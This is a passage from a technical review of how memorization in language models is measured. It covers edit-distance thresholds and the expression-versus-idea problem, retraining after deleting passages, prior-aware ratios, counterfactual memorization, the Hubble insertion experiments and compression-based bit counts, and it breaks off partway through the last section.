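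The judge is another language model, GPT-5-nano. To assess narrative voice, for example, it compares the source and the output on six points, including who narrates, how close the narrator is to the characters and whether the narrator addresses the reader. It rates each point on a five-level scale from "clearly different" to "near-identical". It then weighs the ratings to reach an overall verdict, which PSALM converts to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The prompt assigns about 45% of the weight to point of view and narrative distance together, and about 5% to addressing the reader. Scharrenberg and Sun chose the weights themselves, drawing on case law and literary theory.

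Scharrenberg and Sun checked the system on 50 pairs of texts that they had written to represent the different levels. More than four fifths of the verdicts came within 0.1 of the intended score, which shows that GPT-5-nano usually applies the scale as its designers meant it. The test doesn't show whether the scale matches what a court would decide, and the researchers say that legal experts still need to examine it.

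In their main experiment, Scharrenberg and Sun trained Llama 3.2 1B on about 500 excerpts from Dutch literature published before 1900, which they had translated into modern Dutch and English. For the English texts, the average style score rose from 0.30 or less to at least 0.99, and the content score rose almost as far. The average of exact match, BLEU and ROUGE-L also rose, from below 0.1 to 1.00, so the model was mostly reciting the excerpts, and a recited excerpt has the same style and plot as the original. The experiment therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the model had appropriated style beyond verbatim copying. The prompts also changed, from general themes before training to the training questions afterward. Better evidence would be a high style score on outputs that share little wording with the source, from a model given the same prompts before and after training. Later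 unlearning removed the exact matches but left some stylistic similarity.

### Whether a threshold can separate expression from ideas

Approximate scores run from 0 to 1, but no value in that range reliably separates outputs that copy the author's expression from outputs that take only the ideas.

Edit distance can miss copied expression, at least if "expression" has its wider legal meaning. Suppose one writer retells a novel scene by scene in new words, keeping every twist, and another borrows only the premise that an orphan discovers magical powers. The retelling takes far more from the novel, but both texts score near the bottom on edit-distance similarity because neither shares sentences with it. Learned Hand argued that copyright cannot be limited to the literal text because otherwise "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". Lowering the similarity threshold enough to catch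 the retelling would also flag unrelated English passages, since they share words such as "the" and "of".

Texts separated by a small distance can also differ greatly in meaning. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word but contradict each other.

If "expression" means only the particular wording, as it does in most research on memorization, a distance score measures the right thing, but there is no obvious cutoff. In the mosaic memory experiments, an altered version's contribution fell gradually as the researchers replaced more tokens.

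One reply is that the purpose of a test can set the threshold between a copy and a retelling, so the border doesn't have to be natural. Ippolito and colleagues note that what counts as memorizing differs between English and computer code. A talk on *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* similarly argues that the definition of training-set membership should match the consequences one cares about.

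How closely an output must match the training data to count as a copy depends on the purpose of the test, and no single threshold is correct. Suppose the training data contain a random 20-digit account number, and the model outputs it with two digits wrong. A random guess would come that close only about once in six quadrillion attempts, so the near-match is excellent evidence that the model stored the number. But someone worried about theft from the account should count only an exact match, because a number with two wrong digits is nearly harmless.

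This reply seems right for wording. It implies that a statement such as "the model memorized 2.57% of the passages" is incomplete without the tolerance and the reason for choosing it. However, edit distance still can't test for a retold plot, because choosing a tolerance to suit a purpose doesn't make the measure sensitive to plot. Detecting a retelling requires a measure of events or characters, which needs its own threshold. Chen and colleagues set theirs at more than five events, and someone with another purpose could defend three or ten.

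## Text a model can complete without having stored it

An exact or approximate match shows how much of a text's wording a model can produce, but not whether it had to store the text to do so. To find out, researchers have deleted passages from the training data and retrained the model. Another method, which takes less compute, compares the probability of a passage's ending after its own opening with the probability of the same ending after unrelated text.

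### Deleting the passages and retraining

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, ran the following experiment:

1. Train a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. Give it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and record each case in which it produces the next 25 exactly under greedy decoding.
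3. Delete the recorded 50-token sequences from the training data.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining data, and test it on the deleted sequences.

The weakest filter deleted a 50-token stretch of training text only if every token matched a recorded sequence. Stricter filters also deleted stretches that shared a shorter run of tokens with a recorded sequence. The table gives the results for a model with 1.6 billion weights, which had originally completed 151,598 sequences.

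| Length of shared run that led to deletion | Training tokens kept | Deleted sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Models of three other sizes gave similar results. They still completed 40% to 48% of the texts after exact deletion and 1% to 2% after the strictest filtering. The strictest filter also removed almost a third of the training text, so losing other material may have caused some of the final drop.

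Near-copies explain many of the completions that survived exact deletion. The new model could still recite the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, because other pages quoted it with different punctuation or a different introduction. The researchers picked six surviving sequences at random, searched the training data for texts within 20 edits of each, and found near-copies of all six.

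Other passages came from templates. One genealogy website uses the same questions about family origin and coat of arms for every surname. Because the surname interrupts the shared wording, two families' pages may share only short runs of words. A slide-sharing site prints each presentation's title twice, so the model needed only to repeat the title from the prompt.

The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and lists of consecutive dates. As the filter became stricter, GPT-2 XL, which was trained on different data, could also complete a growing share of the surviving sequences. The researchers found no completion that did more than piece together similar texts or continue a recognizable pattern.

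One surviving completion fits neither description well. Given a numbered list of presidents that broke off partway through John Adams's dates in office, the model continued with Thomas Jefferson and James Madison and gave the correct dates. No rule generates those names and dates, and the filter had removed every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with the list. The model had presumably learned the facts from texts that worded them differently.

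Liu and colleagues also showed that someone who prepares training data can deliberately evade definitions of membership based on word overlap.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-deletion test while retraining OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens. They picked 1,000 sequences that an existing version of the model completed, many of them software licences and website boilerplate, and replaced every training sequence that contained one. The new model still completed 74.4% of them. A higher figure than in the earlier test would be expected if a larger collection holds more variants of the same boilerplate. They did not try stricter filters, which would have tested this explanation.

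The experiments show that an exact completion can't prove that the exact passage was in the training data. The 40% and 74% figures don't measure how much memorized text is really generalization, because a model that recites the Sixth Amendment has stored its wording, even if it learned that wording from slightly different copies. The figures may also be lower for text further down the page, since Liu and colleagues tested only the openings of documents, where websites tend to put titles, menus and standard notices.

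### Subtracting what is predictable

Cooper and colleagues use the comparison against unseen text described earlier to answer some readers who take such results to mean that extraction is poor evidence of memorization. By that standard, the Sixth Amendment is memorized because unseen legal prose would be far less predictable, but the alphabet is not, since a model will continue an unseen alphabetical index just as easily.

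A simpler version of this correction appears in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026). It gives the model a fixed number of preceding tokens at each point in a famous text and counts how often the model's first choice is the correct next token. It then subtracts the average result for obscure works:

lifted accuracy = accuracy on the famous text − average accuracy on obscure texts

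If a model predicts 80% of the tokens in a famous novel and 45% in little-known novels, its lifted accuracy is 35 percentage points. Subtracting the 45% removes what the model can predict from its general knowledge of English, as long as the little-known novels are about as hard to predict as the famous one would be for a model that had never seen it.

### Prior-aware memorization

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, look for the baseline within the same model. They start from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a suffix given its prefix to the probability of the prefix given the suffix:

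P(suffix | prefix) = P(prefix | suffix) × P(suffix) ÷ P(prefix)

P(suffix) is the probability of the suffix when nothing is known about the text before it. The left-hand side can be high simply because P(suffix) is high. After "The murder was committed by", a model may write "John Doe" because that placeholder name is common everywhere. Or it can be high because the suffix is closely tied to this particular prefix. Dividing both sides by P(suffix) isolates the tie:

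P(suffix | prefix) ÷ P(suffix) = P(prefix | suffix) ÷ P(prefix)

A passage is prior-aware memorized if it meets two conditions:

- P(suffix | prefix) is greater than a threshold m, so that the model has a real chance of producing the suffix.
- P(suffix | prefix) ÷ P(suffix) is greater than a threshold n, so that the suffix is much more probable after its own prefix than in general.

The model supplies P(suffix | prefix) directly. To get P(suffix) exactly, one would have to try every possible prefix, so Tiwari and colleagues draw 5,000 prefixes at random from the training data and take the average:

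P(suffix) ≈ [P(suffix | q₁) + P(suffix | q₂) + … + P(suffix | q₅₀₀₀)] ÷ 5000

Suppose two four-token names each have a probability of 0.02 after their own prefixes. A user would need 50 attempts on average to obtain either one, and both would get the same result in an extraction test. One is a large country's name, which has an average probability of 0.01 after random prefixes, so its ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2. The other is an obscure club's name, which has an average probability of 0.00001, so its ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.00001 = 2,000. With m = 0.01 and n = 100, both names meet the first condition, but only the club's name meets the second.

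The sampled average can be badly wrong for rare suffixes. Suppose a suffix is almost certain after one prefix in 100,000 and almost impossible after any other. Its true average is about 0.00001, but a sample of 5,000 prefixes will contain none that make the suffix likely about 95% of the time. The estimate will then be far too low and the ratio far too high.

### What the prior-aware test found

Tiwari and colleagues first compared their ratio with counterfactual memorization, which measures how much better a model does on a text when that text was in its training data. They trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia articles and chose 50 passages that ended in a name. Some names were common, like "United States of America", which occurred about 500 times, and others occurred only once. For each passage, they trained another model on data that omitted that combination of prefix and name but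 kept the name everywhere else it occurred.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. That is enough to rank passages roughly, which is all the researchers claim, but one measure accounts for only about half the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The ratio needs no retraining, whereas this small comparison required 50 additional training runs for each repetition.

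They then applied the test to Meta's OPT and Llama models. In the largest of these, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an extraction test would count as memorized failed the prior-aware test. The share that passed generally fell as models grew. Even among extractable passages known to occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed. However, exact counts miss near-copies, so some of these passages may have had many in the training data.

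The highest failure rate, 90%, comes from names only four tokens long, many of them countries, politicians and celebrities. A model can often guess such a name from context, so this rate is weak evidence about whole paragraphs. For 50-token suffixes, between 4 and 29 passed, depending on the OPT model and threshold, so percentages based on them are imprecise.

The choice of n is a more serious problem. Tiwari and colleagues set it separately for each model by splitting phrases they considered easy to predict, such as "Please let me know if you have any questions", in half and averaging the ratios. But the second half of a phrase can be easy to predict from the first and still be rare after random text. If it has a probability of 0.5 after the first half and 0.0001 after random prefixes, its ratio is 5,000. A passage can therefore fail the test without being common, if it is less closely tied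 to its opening than the average stock phrase is.

The researchers checked other values of n. For the short names, the number that passed was stable until they cut the threshold by more than half. They acknowledge that the right threshold depends on the model and how varied its training data are, and that theirs does not guarantee any particular rate of false positives.

So far the test has been run only on base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Random web text may not fairly represent the text that comes before a chatbot's answer. The test also requires a sample of the training data and the token probabilities that companies usually hide.

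### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

Instead of setting a single boundary, Prashanth and colleagues sort exactly reproduced passages into three groups. They used prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens each and applied these rules:

- Recitation: the passage has at least six copies in the training data. Examples include licences and Bible verses.
- Reconstruction: the passage repeats itself or contains numbers that increase by a fixed step.
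- Recollection: the passage meets neither condition.

To test whether the groups were useful, they used features such as the number of copies and the rarity of the words to predict which passages a model would memorize. Separate statistical models for the three groups generally predicted this better than a single model for all passages. The number of copies mattered for rare passages, but additional copies beyond five had hardly any effect. Rare words made a recollection candidate less likely to be memorized.

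The examples of "recollection" may not show a model remembering a text after a few encounters, despite the name. Many of them were legal or religious texts, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model had learned small differences between translations or section numbers. If so, these passages have few exact copies but many near-copies, like those that survived deletion in the retraining experiment.

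In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained image-recognition networks to sort passages into the groups using only the model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. If the groups reflected different mechanisms, the networks should have been able to tell them apart. The researchers scored each taxonomy by its worst category, using a measure that combines the share of the category's passages that the networks found with the share of those labels that were correct. The taxonomy of Prashanth and colleagues scored 64.7%, and the networks often mistook recollection for the other groups.

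A simpler division into "guess", "recall" and "not memorized" scored 89.0%. A passage counts as a guess if roughly half or more of its suffix can be inferred from the prefix, and as recall if the model reproduces it when less can be inferred. The simpler division still did better after the researchers adjusted for three categories being easier to tell apart than four. They found no meaningful difference in attention weights between a random string and a licence with 50 or 1,000 copies.

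That result suggests that a model retrieves a random string and a licence header in a similar way, but someone investigating where a text came from still needs to know whether the text had one copy or a thousand. The evidence comes from three Pythia models and covers only the attention parts of the network.

### Following the frequencies in the training data

Short answers rarely give an extraction test enough text to work with. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, proposed a measure for them called distributional memorization, which is how closely a model's probabilities follow the frequencies in its training data. They pair phrases from a question with related phrases from its correct answer, such as "capital of France" with "Paris", and calculate

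frequency = documents containing both phrases ÷ occurrences of the question phrase

They then rank all the pairs by this frequency and again by the probability the model gives the answer phrase. The correlation between the two rankings is the distributional memorization for the task. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

For Pythia models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. It was weaker for the knowledge questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and fell as models grew. There was no statistically significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper concludes that models rely more on memorization for factual questions and more on generalization for reasoning.

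The conclusion about facts is plausible, but the mathematics result only weakly supports the other half. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, and a model that cannot do a task may show no correlation because it has learned neither the answers nor the method. A positive correlation is also ambiguous because, as Wang and colleagues point out, more relevant training data can improve generalization as well as memorization.

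*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a variant that uses the wording just before each token instead of pairs of phrases. It finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. For trivia and exam questions, these counts never matched the models' probabilities better than the phrase pairs did. Both versions describe a whole task, so neither can show whether a model has memorized a particular novel.

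### Whether "common" means "abstract"

Tiwari and colleagues contrast memorized text with statistically common text, and describe producing the latter as generalization. This works for a placeholder such as "John Doe", but not in general. The licence header's wording is common only because it has been copied many times, and copying a text does not make its wording apply more widely.

The prior-aware test gives a sensible answer for a long licence header only because it measures the suffix's average probability after random web text, rather than its frequency in the training data. Random web text hardly ever leads into a licence, so the suffix should have a low average probability and a high ratio. Tiwari and colleagues do report that some of their highest scores belong to boilerplate, such as companies' terms and conditions, that appears word for word in several places on the web.

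A model retrained without a novel might still complete the novel's famous first page from quotations on other websites, but it would have stored those sentences rather than generalized.

The counting sequence causes the opposite error. Its continuation is very improbable after a random paragraph, so the ratio is enormous and the sequence passes the prior-aware test as easily as the random string does. A high ratio shows that the suffix depends on its prefix, but a learned rule creates that dependence just as storage does. Changing the prefix can separate the two. A model that has learned to count should also continue correctly from 48,317, where a stored list from 1 to 1000 would not help.

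Changing the prefix can show that a single completion contains both memorized wording and learned abstraction. If a licence header begins with an invented company name and the model inserts that name correctly further down, the model has learned how the template works, but the sentences around the name are stored wording.

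## Counterfactual memorization

To measure what one training document contributed, researchers compare models that trained on it with models that did not. The difference in how well the two groups predict the document is its counterfactual memorization. Changing the prompt can show how a model completes a text, but not which training documents it needed to learn to do so.

### From labels to whole texts

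The measure comes from work on classifiers, which are models that assign labels to inputs, such as "bird" to a photograph. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined how strongly a training algorithm A memorizes the label yᵢ of example xᵢ in a dataset S:

mem(A, S, i) = P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h trained on S) − P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h trained on S without example i)

In the formula, h is the trained classifier. The formula uses probabilities because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different classifiers. Suppose 99% of classifiers trained with a particular photograph of a kiwi label it correctly, compared with 30% of those trained without it. The photograph's score is 0.69, above Feldman's example threshold of 0.5. A typical photograph of a sparrow would score about 0, because classifiers would label it correctly whether or not it was in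 their training data.

A text has no single label to check. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues therefore replaced the probability of a correct label with a measure M of how well a model predicts the whole text x:

mem(x) = mean of M(x) over models trained with x − mean of M(x) over models trained without x

Their M was the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct, given the true preceding text. Others have used the log probability of the text, and in principle M can be any measure of performance.

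Zhang and colleagues trained many models on random subsets of the data. Each text is in some subsets and missing from others, so the same set of models can be used to score every text. Training two models on data that differ by a single text would not give a usable estimate, because random differences between training runs would obscure the text's effect. It would also take a new pair of models for every text.

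### Why accurate learning can require memorization

Feldman introduced the definition to explain why the most accurate classifiers memorize so much. They typically fit 95% to 100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even on tasks where they get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. The traditional view is that a good training method should keep a model from fitting every oddity in its data.

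Feldman's explanation starts with rare types of example. Suppose a collection of n photographs contains one kiwi. If about one in n photographs in general shows a kiwi, more kiwis will appear among new photographs, and a classifier that memorized this one will probably do better on them. If the photograph instead shows an unusual subject that will almost never recur, memorizing it brings no real benefit. One example is not enough to tell these cases apart. A training method that ignores all such examples will avoid memorizing the unusual subjects but will also misclassify kiwis.

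The cost is large when the data have a long tail, meaning that many rare types together make up a substantial share of all examples. Feldman proved that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of one-off training examples the classifier gets wrong

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a type that occurred exactly once in the training data. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples of 50,000 possible types, with the i-th most common type having a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each one-off example that the classifier fails to fit then adds at least about 0.47/50,000 to its error. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, so a method that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. With ten equally common labels, even the best possible method would have an error of about 15%.

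The theory assumes that a classifier can't work out the labels of rare types from the rest of the data. Later image experiments by Feldman and Zhang support it. Removing the memorized examples from the training data significantly lowered accuracy on new images. Feldman and Zhang also found many pairs of similar, unusual images in which a classifier needed the training image to recognize the new one.

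But memorizing the label "bird" is very different from memorizing a paragraph. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extended the argument to whole examples. They constructed prediction problems, including a version of predicting the next symbol in a sequence, that no method can solve accurately without storing nearly all the information in many of its training examples, even when most of that information is irrelevant to the task. Their proof applies to these constructed problems and does not show that predicting English requires this much memorization.

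### The experiment with 400 models

Zhang and colleagues took about two million documents from each of three collections: news articles (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia (Wiki40B). For each collection, they trained 400 models with about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the documents. On average, 100 of the models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. The ranking of documents by counterfactual memorization was inconsistent between small groups of models, but very similar between separate groups of about 100 or more.

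The table gives the scores of some of the news documents.

| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| Report on job discrimination, all in capital letters | 0.65 |
| Notes for a speech, partly in Arabic | 0.58 |
| Soup recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| Story about a suspended Texas student | 0.28 |
| Template notice about stock options | 0.04 |

Text in unusual formats scored highest, followed by reports of particular events. Templates scored close to 0, but so did some of the hardest documents, such as badly garbled pages, because the models could not learn them even when trained on them. A score near 0 can therefore mean that models predict a text well without training on it or that they predict it badly even after training on it. The two averages distinguish these cases.

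Extraction rates rise with the number of copies, but counterfactual memorization tends to fall. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between an article's counterfactual memorization score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

Readers can infer little about current models from the size of these scores. Each model went through its data 60 times, and accuracy on new text started to fall after about the fifth pass. By the end, the news models correctly predicted 47.59% of tokens in their training articles and 31.09% in new ones. The gap of 16.5 percentage points should roughly equal the average score, and it would probably have been much smaller after a single pass. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained sets of comparison models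 on a larger scale, with up to a billion weights and more than 20 billion tokens of text, though this is still far below the scale of commercial systems.

### What counts as the text

The following table gives the score for three invented texts. The third, a famous page with 1,000 copies in the training data, appears twice because there are two ways to leave it out.

| Text | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Score |
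|---|---|---|---|
| Rare letter | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Boilerplate notice | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Famous page, one copy left out | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Famous page, all 1,000 copies left out | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Models can predict 35% of the letter's tokens from general knowledge of English, and another 60% only if they trained on the letter. They predict the notice almost perfectly even without training on that particular copy. The notice's score does not show whether they learned the wording from other copies or whether it is easy to predict even without them.

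The famous page's score depends on what counts as "the text". If it means one file, the page scores as not memorized, because the comparison model still learns the same words from the other 999 copies. If it means the wording wherever it occurs, the page scores as heavily memorized. Only the comparison model differs between the two rows.

Training on random subsets, as Zhang and colleagues did, in effect leaves out one file. The chance that a random quarter of the data contains none of the 1,000 copies is about 0.75^1000, or less than 1 in 10¹²⁴. Even if a text has only ten copies, about 92% of the models trained without a particular copy will have trained on at least one of the other nine.

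Near-copies raise the same problem. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) describes an experiment in which near-duplicates of some texts were added to the training data. On average, each of these texts had a third as much effect on the model's prediction of that same text as a unique text did, with the rest of the effect spread over the similar texts. It can also be hard to ensure that a comparison model was not trained on the text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a model trained on a collection of code with a reference model that was not. The reference model also reproduced many of the functions nearly word for word. It may have trained on almost identical code from elsewhere, or the functions may have been predictable boilerplate.

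How many copies of a text to leave out of the training data depends on the question. Leaving out a single web page tests whether the model needed that page, but testing whether the model has stored a novel's opening requires leaving out every copy and near-copy. Leaving out all copies also separates the licence header from the counting sequence, which extraction tests and the prior-aware ratio do not. A model trained without any version of the licence could hardly reproduce it, while a model trained without a full list of the numbers from 1 to 1000 could still have learned to count from other text.

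The famous page also illustrates that a model can recite a text whose score is 0. More generally, *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proved that counterfactual memorization and extractability do not bound each other for the kinds of score researchers use in practice.

### Cheaper estimates

The direct comparison that needs the least compute uses two models. *TRAP* (2026) describes splitting the data into random halves and training one model on each, so that every text is in the training data of exactly one model. The difference between the two models' predictions on a text estimates the effect of training on it. This estimate is right on average, but it can be far off for a single text because it also depends on the split and on randomness in training. Gradient methods estimate the effect of leaving out a text without retraining.

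Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, needed only one model, provided that its developers had saved copies of it during training and recorded the order of the data. They used a method from economics called difference-in-differences. It compares how much the model improved on a group of texts after training on them with how much it improved over the same period on texts it never trained on:

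effect = (score on the trained texts afterward − score just before) − (score on the held-out texts afterward − score just before)

Suppose the average log probability of the trained texts rises from −5,000 to −4,900, while that of the held-out texts rises from −5,020 to −4,960. The improvement of 60 on the held-out texts suggests that the model would have improved by 60 on the trained texts without training on them. It improved by 100, so the estimated effect of training on them is 40. This estimate assumes that the model would have improved equally on both groups if it had trained on neither. Random ordering of the data makes that assumption plausible.

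Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models. Larger models memorized more and retained more. In the 70-million-parameter model, training on a text had no measurable effect beyond the point when the model saw it, whereas in larger models the effect faded for about 25,000 training steps and then levelled off. By the end of the first pass through the data, many of the earlier texts no longer had a detectable effect, and the most recent ones had the largest. The 12-billion-parameter model showed a pattern closely resembling that of the 410-million-parameter model, so developers could use a small model to predict how a larger one will memorize.

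Lesci and colleagues' method estimates memorization in the particular model that someone has downloaded. This is an advantage over averaging many training runs, which describes how models of a certain design tend to behave. However, the method doesn't score individual texts. Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so each estimate is an average for a group of about a million sequences, from which the researchers sampled 100.

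### A stricter baseline

Ghosh and colleagues object that counterfactual memorization counts some ordinary learning as memorization. A model trained with a text usually gets better at it sooner than one trained without it, but the second model may catch up as it learns more of the language. They propose a stricter measure, contextual memorization, which uses the lowest loss the text ever reaches in a model trained without it:

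counterfactual score = 1 − (current loss with the text ÷ current loss without it)

contextual score = 1 − (current loss with the text ÷ lowest loss without it at any stage)

Negative values count as 0. Suppose that early in training the loss is 1.2 with the text and 1.3 without it, which gives a counterfactual score of 0.08. If the loss without the text later falls to a low of 1.0, the contextual score at that early point is 0, because general learning alone would eventually have brought the loss below 1.2. Late in training, the model without the text starts memorizing its other training texts, and its loss on this one rises to 1.6. If the loss with the text is now 0.4, the counterfactual score is 0.75 and the contextual score is 0.60. The contextual score can never exceed the counterfactual score, because the lowest loss without the text cannot exceed the current one.

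In experiments with artificial languages, Ghosh and colleagues found that some memorization was unavoidable even under the stricter measure. When a model predicted new strings best, it had already memorized nearly all the training strings in a language with little regularity and a sizable share in a more regular one. This resembles Feldman's result for labelling examples, but applies to generating text. Larger training sets lowered both scores, although more of the strings passed a fixed loss threshold.

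The stricter measure matters most when a model is trained on the same data many times, as in these experiments. A model trained on most texts only once has less chance to overfit, so the two scores should usually be closer. Measuring contextual memorization also requires the history of a training run without the text, which hardly anyone has for a large commercial model.

### The Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built the comparison into the training of larger models. They trained eight main models, one standard and one "perturbed" for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion weights) and training set size (100 or 500 billion tokens of web text). The perturbed models' training data also contained book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. The researchers randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert, mostly from 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and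 256. They first deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, so that the counts would be accurate. The inserted material was only 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one, and it did not harm the models' general abilities.

The next table shows how well loss separated inserted texts from texts that were left out (0 copies), for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each value is the probability that a random inserted text has a lower loss than a random left-out text, so 0.5 is chance level. The book passages come from less popular titles.

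| Copies | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A single copy could have a small effect that the values for one copy hide, because some passages are much easier to predict than others. The standard models never trained on the inserted passages, so checking the same passage in one of them can remove that variation. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the inserted tests.

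The same number of copies led to less memorization when the training set was five times larger. Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of timing by training further 1-billion-weight models in which the extra texts appeared only during part of the training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them by any of the tests. It had memorized them more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. This fits the fading that Lesci and colleagues found in Pythia.

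When passages from popular and less popular books had equal numbers of copies in the training data, the 1-billion-weight Hubble models showed no noticeable difference in memorization, and the 8-billion-weight models showed only a slight one. The researchers had expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize because other web pages discuss those books. The result suggests that models reproduce so much of some famous novels mainly because their training data contain more copies and quotations of them, though the Hubble models are too small to show whether this holds for the largest systems.

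Random insertion gives reliable averages for groups of texts, but it works only for texts that someone chose before training. A novelist cannot use it to find out what a finished commercial model learned from their book. It also takes a lot of computation, since training the Hubble models took 200,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

### Whether a high score means stored wording

Zhang and colleagues designed their measure to pick out rare, specific information. For a random string, a high score is a sign that the model has stored the text's expression, since there is nothing else to learn from it. But a text can also be the only source of a general fact or rule, in which case a high score may reflect learning that fact or rule instead.

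Suppose a single training document lists 50 scored hands of an obscure card game without explaining the rules. Models trained on it predict 95% of its tokens, and models trained without it predict 35%. The document's counterfactual memorization score is 0.60, the same as for the rare letter. A model may have stored the 50 results or worked out the scoring rules, and it needed the document for either.

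Testing the models on new hands would separate the two. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for such comparisons, which they call counterfactual influence. It measures the effect of training on x on a different text x′:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = mean of M(x′) over models trained with x − mean of M(x′) over models trained without x

If training on the document also improves predictions for new hands, the models learned something general from it. If it improves predictions only for the 50 hands in the document, the models probably stored the results. *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) makes the same point about classifiers. A mislabelled example and a useful rare one can have equally high memorization scores and differ only in whether training on them improves predictions for other examples.

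Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that high scores mostly reflected specific details the model had stored. The texts that a training document influenced most were nearly identical to it, followed by reports of the same event. Documents with memorization scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence on other texts, probably because many of them were low-quality text from which a model could learn little. The Hubble models likewise improved on the test questions in their training data but hardly at all on other questions from most of the same tests.

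However, larger models may learn more from rare texts. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added invented tasks to the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. If so, results from models with 112 million weights probably understate how often models learn something general from a rare text.

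Facts complicate this further because a model can learn them without storing the sentences that state them. Wei and colleagues trained some models on different paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. When prompted with only a person's name, the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases supplied personal details more accurately than the one trained on exact copies, at least when there were many copies. Comparing the paraphrase-trained model with one that saw no version of a biography would show a large effect, even though the paraphrase-trained model had no single wording to store. Leaving out every document that says Paris is the capital of France would have the same result.

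The meaning of a high score therefore depends on M as well as on what one leaves out. Per-token accuracy mostly measures knowledge of the wording, so it is a poor test of whether a model learned a novel's plot. A better test could score the model's answers to questions about the plot. If leaving out the novel made no difference to the answers, one would have to leave out reviews and study guides too. To test for stored wording, one could compare the novel's sentences with close paraphrases that are about as easy to predict. Training on the novel should raise accuracy much more on the original sentences than on the paraphrases if the model has stored the wording, and by about the same amount on both if it has learned only the story.

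## Counting the bits a model stores

Researchers can also measure memorization by counting the bits of information a model holds about its training data. They can add the counts for separate texts to study how much a model of a given size could store in total.

### Prediction as compression

Software can use a model's predictions to compress text. A method called arithmetic coding gives probable tokens short codes and improbable tokens long ones, and the length of the whole code is almost exactly

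bits(text) = −log₂ P(text)

The number of bits a model needs to encode a passage is the training loss summed over the passage's tokens and converted from natural logarithms to base 2. A 50-token passage takes about 7.6 bits if the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, 50 bits if it gives each a probability of one half, and 780 bits if it assigns equal probability to 50,000 possible tokens at each step.

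Turning the code back into text requires the same model, so whatever information the code leaves out must be in the model. Some of that information is general knowledge of English, which would shorten the code for any novel, and the rest may be specific to one novel.

### Separating memorization from generalization

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, split the information a model has about a dataset into two parts. Unintended memorization is information about that particular dataset, and generalization is information about the process that produced it. For a single text x,

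memorized bits(x) = bits needed to describe x given the process − bits needed given both the process and the model

A model that had learned the grammar of English and nothing else would score 0, because knowing the process already includes knowing the grammar.

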